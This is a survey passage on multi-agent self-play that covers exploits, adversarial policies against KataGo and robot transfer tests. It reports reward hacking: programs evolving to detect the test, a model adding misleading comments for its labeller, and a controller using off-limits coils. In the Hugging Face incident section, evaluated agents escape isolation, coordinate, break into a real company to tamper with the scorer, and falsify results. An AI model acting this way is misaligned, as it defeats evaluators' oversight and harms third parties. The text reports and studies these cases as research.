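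A well-tested world may also contain exploits that earlier agents were too weak to find. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that succeeded 40 percent of the time, an unprecedented rate, without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so every monster looked like a randomly chosen character. When a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. Previous algorithms had not found this exploit, and the researchers suspect theirs did because it explored more effectively.

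### What competition adds

None of the collections compares the same world with and without competition, so they can't show whether competition makes exploits more frequent. They suggest, though, that competition changes what agents can exploit. A lone agent can exploit only the reward and the simulator, while a competing agent can also target its opponent's software or mislead its opponent with signals. Agents that share part of a reward can cooperate against those that don't share it.

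Two cases from *StarCraft II* show how changing the reward can shift the problem from a flaw in the objective to a flaw in the simulated world. Teams of agents fought the game's built-in computer player, which did not learn. When the researchers rewarded damage to enemy units, the agents let some enemies regenerate their shields so that they could damage them again. Rewarding only the result removed the reason to keep enemies alive, and the agents' results improved steadily, so the researchers thought that training was going well. When they watched the games, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where they had control, after which the built-in player took over their units and fought for them.

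Competition also supplies opponents that respond to an exploit, as the hiders did to box surfing, whereas in a single-agent experiment the researcher has to respond. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs similar to Ray's, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant separately and deleted those that were faster than their parents. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and stop copying during the test. Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so a program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal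 environment.

This looks much like an autocurriculum, with the researcher as one of the players. But Ofria wanted to keep the experiment valid, whereas a competing agent only needs to win. It will block an exploit that makes it lose matches but has no reason to block one that it can use too.

### Exploits outside simulators

Krakovna and colleagues argue that exploits won't be limited to simulators, because a simulator bug is one example of a broader problem, a false assumption about the world in which the agent acts. They imagine a system that manages road traffic, whose designers assume that the routing software has no security flaws. A sufficiently capable agent could find flaws that the designers missed.

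Experiments on real equipment have produced similar exploits. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolutionary search to configure a real circuit to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second, without the capacitors that engineers would normally use. According to Dharna and colleagues, the search instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from computers in the laboratory, which were steady enough over the two-thousandths of a second used for scoring. In a fusion experiment in Lausanne, a controller trained by reinforcement learning kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. The physicists were impressed but asked the researchers not to do it again, because it put a dangerous strain on the machine. The researchers removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it.

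Agents can also exploit the program that judges their work. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model added comments to simple puzzles claiming that they required advanced skills, and the second copied those claims into its labels. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labeller. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer, and their actions affected a real company.

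### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit flaws in software. The agents were not serving customers, but the company they attacked was real. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in the agents' records.

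Each agent worked on its own task in a separate, supposedly isolated environment. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded it couldn't solve its task legitimately set up an unauthorised message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted on it, and together they had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

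The investigators found that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. By then the agents already had a general way to obtain the answers, but they had read the paper describing the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would fail them if it was clear that they had cheated. Some agents did break in to steal solutions to the test, which was the motive given in early reports by OpenAI and The Decoder, a technology news site.

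The investigators based this finding on the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Dharna and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know how far they can trust such text, but in this case the agents' actions also support the finding. Some deliberately ended their own runs to give the others information about the scorer, and more than 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained results that agents had falsified on purpose. The falsified results the investigators saw were all easily noticed tests of the technique. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

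The incident is a case of specification gaming, but unlike in hide-and-seek, nobody had put these agents in competition with one another. They shared what they learned, and some gave up their own chances to help the rest. The investigators reported no sign that one agent's success left another worse off, and the behaviour was not driven by an arms race between the agents.

Sharing can have a large effect even if each agent is unlikely to discover anything. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to cheat. If they work separately, on average 1.2 of them will find one. The chance that at least one does so is

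$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70,$$

and if that agent tells the others, all 1,200 can cheat. The figures are invented, but they show why isolation between agents matters. Training makes a habit only of accidents that recur, but a message can pass on a trick after a single success.

The investigation was limited. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the opening of the full report, two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI defined the incident period and supplied the data, and the agreement did not cover how well its safeguards had worked. The investigators took no payment. An unreleased internal model accounted for most of the activity, and the released model GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 percent. In a conference presentation, OpenAI described agents using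 unauthorised message boards during training since May, and said that the compromise of its own systems had continued after 13 July. In August it published a technical report based partly on the investigation. Greenblatt notes that he and his colleagues did not see that report in advance and did not check its claims or those in the presentation.

A single incident, however well documented, doesn't show how often agents cheat. A more systematic approach is to search every run of a test for cheating, including runs that seemed normal. METR (2025) did this on a modest scale in its own evaluations, using simple checks of the agents' written reasoning to detect and catalogue cases. According to The Decoder, METR has since documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.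 To calculate a rate from these logs, companies would also have to publish how many runs they checked.

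## Tests with opponents trained to find weaknesses

Incident logs contain only the failures that happened to occur. Researchers can also look for failures on purpose by training one agent to find another's weaknesses. They stop training the agent being tested, fixing its policy, and train a new opponent whose only goal is to beat it. The frozen agent is called the *victim*, and the policy that learns to beat it is called an *adversarial policy*.

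### How the test works

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, describe the method as a change to the Markov game. Once the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ is fixed, the attacker's action $a_\alpha$ in state $s$ leads to the next state with the probabilities

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

The victim's action $a_\nu$ is now part of how the world behaves, like gravity, so the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent problem. It can learn from the games without knowing the victim's parameters.

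Self-play shows only that an agent can match opponents that learned alongside it and may share its habits. An idealised version of self-play ends in a Nash equilibrium. If a win counts as $+1$ and a loss as $-1$, and the players swap sides equally often, an agent at equilibrium averages at least zero against any opponent. An attacker that wins 97 percent of its games leaves the victim with an average score of $-0.94$, so the victim must be far from equilibrium. The victim's *exploitability* is the highest average score that any opponent could achieve against it. A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker might score higher.

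An attacker could also win by being the better player, which would not reveal a blind spot. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for an attacker that beats the victim but loses to players the victim would beat. They also tracked how much computation the attacker's training used, because anyone could beat an agent by training a stronger one for longer.

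### Opponents that win by lying down

Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against the wrestlers, runners and kickers that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each attacker received a reward only for winning and trained for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker played the blocker and won 86 percent of its games, compared with 47 percent for the normal blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, the attackers also won without standing up, and they beat most victims more often than normal opponents did.

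A Sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88 percent of matches while trying to tackle it. The same approach won only 62 and 45 percent of matches against two other victims, fewer than normal opponents won. Bansal and colleagues had counted a match as a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it, but Gleave and colleagues counted it as a loss for the wrestler that fell. Some of these wins might therefore have been draws under the original rule.

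To find out why the victims collapsed, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent's position by replacing those numbers with fixed values from a typical start. The normal blocker then won 78 percent of games, up from 47, but the blinded runner won 99 percent of its games against the attacker. The attacker hardly blocked, and nearly all of its success came from what the runner saw. Extra information never makes an ideal reasoner worse off on average, so the problem was how the runner's policy responded to it.

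Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of games in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the victims. The attackers must have found particular postures that disrupted them. In Kick and Defend, limp and random opponents won 30 to 50 percent of games against some victims, which makes the attackers' results there less remarkable.

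The attack worked poorly on the four-legged ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker can confuse a victim in more ways when it controls more of what the victim observes. An opponent's joint positions make up 24 numbers for a humanoid but only 15 for an ant. This may be right, but an ant is also much harder to knock over, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10 percent. A runner retrained against the attacker alone no longer played well against the normal blocker. A runner retrained against both did better, but still lost to the normal blocker 57 percent of the time, about ten points more than before retraining. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, new attackers beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first attacker had beaten the original. They won differently,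 by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, because tripping a runner is at least a physical way to stop it.

### A superhuman victim

A simulated humanoid that can barely run may fail simply because it is a poor player, so Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo plays far better than any human at 4,096 visits.

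An untrained attacker would lose every game to a strong version of KataGo, so Wang and colleagues started it against early versions. They moved it on to a later version whenever its win rate passed a threshold, and finally let KataGo search more deeply. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required access to a copy of the program, though not to its parameters.

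The first attacker took only 20 days of computing on one graphics processor to train, and it won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Those rules gave KataGo no points for an area that contained a few of the attacker's stones. Human players usually agree to remove such hopeless stones, so the attack depended partly on the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked it by restricting when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost 1,000 games out of 1,000.

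The researchers repeated the training against the protected version of KataGo and obtained a more serious attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. Its estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before it loses the ring.

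This *cyclic attack* won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the attack still won 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Human amateurs beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals, even though Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that such cycles become rarer as play approaches perfection.

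Humans can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and one of the researchers, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other leading programs. The attacking program had not trained against two of these, and it won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine understood the idea behind the attack and could adapt it, so he was able to beat Leela Zero with it as well.

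KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He suspected that the network judges whether a group is safe by passing information between neighbouring stones. This shortcut works in more than 99.9 percent of cases but fails when the stones form a loop. Large loops are rare in self-play, so training did little to correct this. Wu was more than 70 percent confident in the general idea.

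### Three attempts at a defence

Some weaknesses of Go programs have disappeared after targeted work. Wang mentions the ladder (a long zigzag chase across the board) and a complicated opening sequence called the Flying Dagger, neither of which now wins consistently against top programs. These cases gave reason to hope that the weakness involving rings would disappear too.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which Wu had already begun using in December 2022, was to start a small share of KataGo's self-play games from positions that contained rings. In the second, KataGo trained against the latest attacker and then a new attacker trained against KataGo, for nine rounds. The third was a new program trained from scratch with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant points on the board directly, in case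 KataGo's weakness came from the local processing in its network.

| Victim | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
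| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467%* |

\* Most of this went into the original attacker. Adapting it to the new victim took less computing than the victim's own training.

Each defence worked against the attackers the victim had trained on. The original attacker won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network, even at 32 visits. But every defended program lost to an attacker trained against it. Nearly all the new attacks were variations on the ring, with differences in size or in the stones inside that hardly matter to a human defender.

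A new kind of attack, the *gift attack*, set up a position in which KataGo's December 2023 network needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. It won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but became less effective when KataGo searched more.

The arms race did make the program harder to beat. A fresh attacker that had never met the intermediate versions won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. However, the hardened network was weaker in ordinary play, losing 66 percent of games to the original undefended network when both used equal search. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a way to produce many varied attacks with less computing might eventually make a full defence possible.

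The vision transformer's failure shows that local processing cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an agent that plays only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge. They do not rule out a more general problem with neural networks, or that a deeper transformer would do better. They report that a network combining both designs, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), was more robust than an ordinary one of similar size but still vulnerable on some ring positions.

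The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's training site announced stronger networks in March and April 2026, one of them much larger. Greater strength did not remove the weakness in the past, but these networks have also trained on more ring positions, so it is unclear how easily a new attacker could beat them.

Recent work has extended the method to other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that in the card game Legends of Code and Magic, agents that were closely matched against one another differed by 28 points against an attacker trained to beat them. That result comes from one training run per defence, but it suggests that a close contest between agents is a poor guide to how exploitable each one is. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search that takes less computation, finding situations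 where an agent plays badly without having to train an attacker.

The method needs changing when the players' interests partly coincide, because an ordinary attacker can then hurt its partner by refusing to cooperate. In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), such an attacker collected no coins and every victim scored zero, which revealed nothing about the victims. A modified attacker that could not profit from sabotage found a real weakness in one of them. That victim relied on agents moving clockwise around each other when they met, and it got stuck when its partner didn't.

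### Blind spots and faulty physics

In the equation for a frozen victim, $T_\alpha$ combines the simulator's rules with the victim's behaviour, and the learning algorithm cannot distinguish them. It treats a ramp sliding through a wall and a runner collapsing at the sight of a body on the floor alike, as events that lead to reward. In each case, optimisation finds situations that earlier training or testing had not covered. KataGo's training contained few large rings, and the simulator's developers had presumably not tested every way of pushing a ramp into a corner.

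The two exploits differ in where they work. The ring trick works on a real Go board, because KataGo plays by the real rules, but only against players who share KataGo's blind spot. Pushing a ramp through a wall would defeat any seeker in the hide-and-seek simulator, but it would not work with a real ramp.

### Do humans have blind spots too?

People also make predictable mistakes, and an agent with a weakness can still be very strong in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap. According to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin had asked for the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had won while giving a KataGo bot nine stones, though the two players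 faced different versions of the program. KataGo is strong against people who play normal Go but loses that advantage against someone who knows about the rings.

The first point is less convincing as a defence. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called *human robustness*. A system falls short of it if a well-informed observer could hand a few of the system's decisions to an ordinarily skilled human who would, without hindsight, consistently and deliberately get a much better result. A human-robust system may still fail, but only where people would fail too. None of the defended Go programs meets this standard. Humans surely have blind spots in Go, but an amateur can resist these attacks almost every time, by capturing the group inside the ring or by not giving away the two stones.

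### What the attacker is allowed

The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the attacker plays an enormous number of games against an opponent that can't adapt, and no human champion has been tested under those conditions. A person who lost to the same trick ten times would probably change something. So would an opponent in continuing self-play, as the hiders did when seekers began to surf. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that update the victim while an attacker is still learning, but they did not test any.

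A frozen opponent is still realistic. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then stop changing it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. Anyone can also download KataGo and practise against it in private. Pelrine needed less access than that to the bot he beat, although the game records he studied came from a long computer search.

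The test is also better at finding weaknesses than at ruling them out. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared six defended agents using 432 versions of one attack. Settings that worked well against one defence often failed against another, so an agent that withstands a few attackers may still be vulnerable to one that wasn't tried. These attackers distort what an agent observes instead of playing against it, but tests with trained opponents have a similar problem.

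## Tests of what carries over to other tasks and to real robots

Researchers use a *transfer test* to find out whether an agent has learned anything useful outside its own game. They give the agent a new task and compare its performance with that of agents that trained differently or not at all. A trained attacker can reveal where a policy fails, but it can't answer this question. Baker and colleagues proposed transfer tests as a way to measure progress in hide-and-seek. They also compared competition with another way of getting agents to learn without a set task.

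### Competition compared with curiosity

*Intrinsic motivation* means rewarding an agent for meeting something new rather than for reaching a goal. Researchers often describe such agents as curious. In the main version that Baker and colleagues tried, the software counts how often the world has been in each state $S$ and pays the agent

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(S)}}$$

where $N(S)$ is the count. The first visit to a state earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01, so the agent does best by continually producing new states. The researchers started these agents and the objects in one quarter of the arena, which left plenty of new territory to explore.

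The results depended on what the software counted as a state. When it recorded only the positions of the boxes, the agent moved around a lot and pushed them. When it also recorded which way the boxes faced and how fast they moved, or recorded everything that hide-and-seek agents observe, the boxes moved much less. This is probably because almost any state is new when the description is that detailed, so an agent can collect its reward without touching a box. The software divided each measurement into 30 ranges, so the position of one box, which takes two numbers, has 900 possible values, while a description with six numbers has 729 million. Another method, which rewards the agent for states where one neural network fails to predict another's output, did slightly better with the full observations.

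Baker and colleagues conclude that curiosity works in a complex world only if a designer selects the features that matter, while self-play does not need this. OpenAI adds that the curious agents moved objects around without obvious direction, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters and did other things that people can recognise.

The contrast is real but somewhat overstated, because humans also guided hide-and-seek through its rules. The designers chose a game in which shelter is valuable, gave the agents boxes they could lock, and gave the hiders a head start. Movement is also a rough measure of useful activity, because a hider that builds a fort quickly and then sits still moves less than an agent that pushes boxes around for the whole episode.

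### Five tests in the same world

In the transfer tests, Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek agents with curiosity-driven agents and with agents that started from scratch. Each test has one player and uses the same kinds of objects and actions as hide-and-seek.

| Test | Task | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes move left or right behind walls, then predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
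| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction from Blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter Construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

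In four of the five tests, the agents continued to learn on the new task. For Object Counting, the researchers left the agent's network unchanged and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from the network's memory. This tests whether the agent already keeps track of things it can no longer see. Each box goes left or right at random, so a classifier that always answered "three" would be right about 31 percent of the time.

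The shelter result is the most surprising, because agents that had built shelters over hundreds of millions of episodes learned to enclose a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents that had never moved a box. Baker and colleagues believe that the skills are "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". The network seems to have learned to put boxes in chosen places only as part of playing hide-and-seek, so training for a new task has to separate that skill from the rest of the game. They suggest that the three modest successes came from reusing the network's representations of rooms and objects, and that the other two tests would have required it to reuse whole skills.

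The design of the tests may have made skills harder to reuse. Before each test, the researchers replaced the network's final layer with random values. That layer turns the network's representations into actions, so a useful representation could survive the change more easily than a practised movement. The agents also received zeros in place of the usual information about other players. The shelter test took place in an empty room, while hiders often build against interior walls. The result is still disappointing for anyone who hoped the agents had learned a general building skill, but it doesn't show how much of that skill they lacked and how much they had but couldn't use.

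#### Scores at each stage of the arms race

Baker and colleagues also ran the tests on agents taken from each of the six stages of hide-and-seek. If each new strategy had added to a general ability, later agents should have done better on every test. They did better on Lock and Return, where the score rose at every stage and agents from the last stage scored 20 percent higher than agents from the first.

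Object Counting showed nearly the opposite. Agents from the first stage, when both teams only ran and chased, did far better than all the alternatives, but they lost this ability as training continued. This may be because keeping track of moving opponents behind walls matters most before anyone builds a fort, though the researchers did not test this. In the two building tests, the stage made little difference to scores. Agents from the first stage did about as well as the rest, even though they had not yet learned to use boxes or ramps.

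So an agent can learn a more elaborate strategy without getting better at the task the strategy seems to involve. The evidence is limited, because most averages come from three runs and the differences are small. The tests also ran in the same kind of simulated world, so they measure how well skills carry over to new goals but not to new physics.

### A wrestler in the wind

OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* (2017) had reported a more striking case of transfer two years earlier. A humanoid trained in the wrestling game Sumo stayed upright in simulated wind it had never encountered, while agents trained to walk "would fall over immediately". The numbers behind this claim, from Bansal and colleagues, are less dramatic.

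Each trial lasted up to 500 time steps. The agent had 50 steps to steady itself before the first gust, and a new gust followed every 50 steps. Each gust lost 10% of its remaining force at every step, so only about half a percent was left when the next arrived. The table gives the average number of steps before each agent fell, over 200 trials.

| Strength of gust | Wrestler | Walker |
|---|---|---|
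| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The wrestler lasted about twice as long as the walker in the weaker winds, but its lead narrowed as the wind grew stronger. In the strongest wind, the wrestler fell on average 73 steps after the first gust, and the walker fell after 45.

The wrestler had a skill that worked without an opponent, but competition may not fully explain it. The wrestler had trained to stay on its feet inside a small ring, while the walker had trained to move forward, and the gusts hit it as it walked. A fairer comparison would use an agent that had trained alone to stand still while the simulator pushed it from random directions. If that agent did as well as the wrestler, the benefit would come from practice at being pushed, and an opponent is only one way to provide that practice.

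### Many games instead of one

Baker and colleagues expected skills to become more general once agents had to use them in more varied worlds. At DeepMind, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea on a much larger scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. Their simulated world, XLand, generates landscapes, objects and games automatically. A game gives each player a goal built from simple conditions, such as being near, seeing or holding something. Hide-and-seek needs only one condition per player, with the seeker trying to see the hider and the hider trying not to be seen.

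The agent receives its own goal and the view from its position as input, but not the other players' goals. It earns one point for every time step in which its goal is met, and an episode has 900 steps. Some games are fully competitive, some are fully cooperative and many lie in between.

An agent learns little from most randomly generated games, because they are too easy or too hard. The software therefore tested each game before using it for training. For example, it could accept a game only if the agent reliably beat a player that moved at random by more than two points, but rarely scored more than 450. An agent learns most from an opponent of similar strength, and this test applies the same principle to whole tasks. As the agents improved, the selected games became more competitive and the opponents stronger, although nobody had programmed the software to favour either.

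Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, each of which learned partly by imitating the best agent of the generation before. In the first two generations, they rewarded the agent for reaching a goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. This taught the agents to change things, but not to maintain a good result. The later generations trained for the normal reward.

The researchers tested the agents on games kept out of training and scaled each score against a reference score for that game. By the end of the second generation, the best agent earned some reward in 91 percent of the test games, but its 10th-percentile score (the level it met or exceeded in nine games out of ten) was only 23 percent of the reference. The final agent earned some reward in 95 percent of the games, including every one that humans could solve. Its 10th-percentile score was 82 percent of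 the reference, and its median was 112 percent. The 10th-percentile and median scores are better evidence of skill than the share of games with some reward, because one successful step in 900 is enough to count as some reward.

The final agent also did well at hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having trained on either. When Stooke and colleagues trained it on a new task for 100 million more steps, which took about half an hour, its score often rose sharply. Agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps often failed completely. The agent's earlier training thus helped much more than hide-and-seek training did in the five tests.

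Variety is a plausible reason for the difference, but the two projects also differed in other ways. XLand agents receive a description of their goal in the same format for every game, and their network was designed to use it, whereas the hide-and-seek agents had to work out a new goal from the reward alone. XLand's test games also recombine the shapes, colours and conditions of the training games. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally applicable rather than ideal for any particular game. For instance, it would experiment with objects until it recognised that it had met its goal.

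The XLand results also can't show how much of this came from competition. When the researchers removed both the selection of games and the early training on reaching and undoing goals, the agent learned nothing meaningful, even though it still had a varied set of other players. DeepMind's later agent AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), suggests that rivals are not essential. It trained in a new version of XLand on tasks for one player or for two players with a shared goal. With several attempts at each task and a memory that carried over between them, it adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did.

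### From poker to mathematics

Researchers can use language models to test transfer between tasks that have much less in common. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game, then tested them on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. A single model played both sides of each game, wrote out its reasoning before every move, and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

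A player who moves first in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win from that position deserves less credit. The researchers therefore kept a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the results for each game $G$ and each role $p$, and trained the model on the difference

$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

where $R_p$ is the result of the match for that player. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning. Their written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their average score on the reasoning questions fell from 44 to 40 percent.

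The table gives the average scores on the eight sets of questions. The models in the middle column learned by imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model, instead of by self-play.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
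| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play raised the average score of every model, even though the games contain no school mathematics. But the large gains were all in "base" models, which have learned to predict text but have had little training in answering questions. The Llama model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already been trained on reasoning, gained 1.4.

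Part of the improvement in the base models may therefore come from learning to write out their reasoning and finish with an answer, which other kinds of training also teach. Imitation alone produced more than half of the gain in both Qwen base models. The game results also suggest this. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fixed opponent, the smaller Qwen model won an average of 18.7 percent of games before self-play and 59.5 percent after it, across the three training games and three new ones. A model trained to follow instructions but not to play these games won 57.6 percent.

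Liu and colleagues also varied the opponent, which is the most useful test of whether competition matters. Training against a player that moved at random made the model worse. Training against a fixed language model helped at first, then stopped helping, and produced smaller gains on the reasoning questions than self-play. The gains from self-play therefore depended partly on having an opponent that kept improving, not just on practising a game and writing out moves.

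Liu and colleagues' interpretation of the win rates is less convincing. The model that trained against a fixed opponent went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 percent, while the self-play model stayed close to 50 percent against its own recent versions. The researchers take the rise as a sign that the first model was exploiting its opponent rather than continuing to learn. However, a model that was really improving would also win more often against a fixed opponent, and the win rate in self-play does not measure progress.

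To find out what had carried over, researchers had another language model label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 answers to mathematics problems. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of the mathematics answers. They calculated expected values in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of the answers, which makes sense because few mathematics problems call for it. These figures are consistent with the models learning habits in the games and using them elsewhere, but they don't prove it, because the training could have encouraged the same habits separately in games and in mathematics.

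Training on several games also helped less than the main result suggests. The smaller Qwen model scored 43.4 points after training only on poker and 44.5 after training on all three games. All five models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show whether self-play on simple games would help much stronger models.

### Real robots as a filter

Running a strategy on a real robot is a different kind of transfer test because the goal stays the same while the physics changes. Strategies that need a flaw in the simulated world, such as box surfing or pushing ramps through walls, would fail on a robot. A strategy that works on a robot may still be undesirable, but it does not depend on such a flaw.

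A policy that fails on a real robot has not necessarily exploited a flaw in the simulator. The robot's motors may respond more slowly than the simulated ones, or the air may behave differently. Randomising the physics during training reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, so the most informative experiments train several policies in the same simulator and test them on the same robot.

#### Drone racing

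Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, did this with 32-gram four-rotor drones. Two drones learned together in simulation to race through a series of gates. Each earned 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. They lost points for crashing and for turning too abruptly.

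A drone that leads for a whole lap of six gate passes earns 110 points before penalties, while one that follows it through every gate earns 30. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and the reward depends on more than the result of the race. It still leaves the drones to find their own route and speed. The usual reward in drone racing gives them much more direction, since it pays them at every step for getting closer to the next gate:

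$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the gate at time $t$. A drone that has to fly away from the gate to get round an obstacle loses reward for doing so.

Pasumarti and colleagues trained drones alone and in pairs, with each kind of reward. They used two tracks, a figure of eight and a more complex one, each with and without obstacles. The table shows how often the drones trained alone completed three laps in simulation.

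| Track | Reward for progress | Reward for gates and laps |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100% | 100% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | 0% | 98% |
| Complex | 98% | 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

Changing the reward was enough to solve the figure of eight with obstacles, even without competition. But on the open tracks, drones that trained alone with rewards for gates and laps flew 12 to 14 percent slower than those rewarded for progress, because speed mattered less with no opponent to beat.

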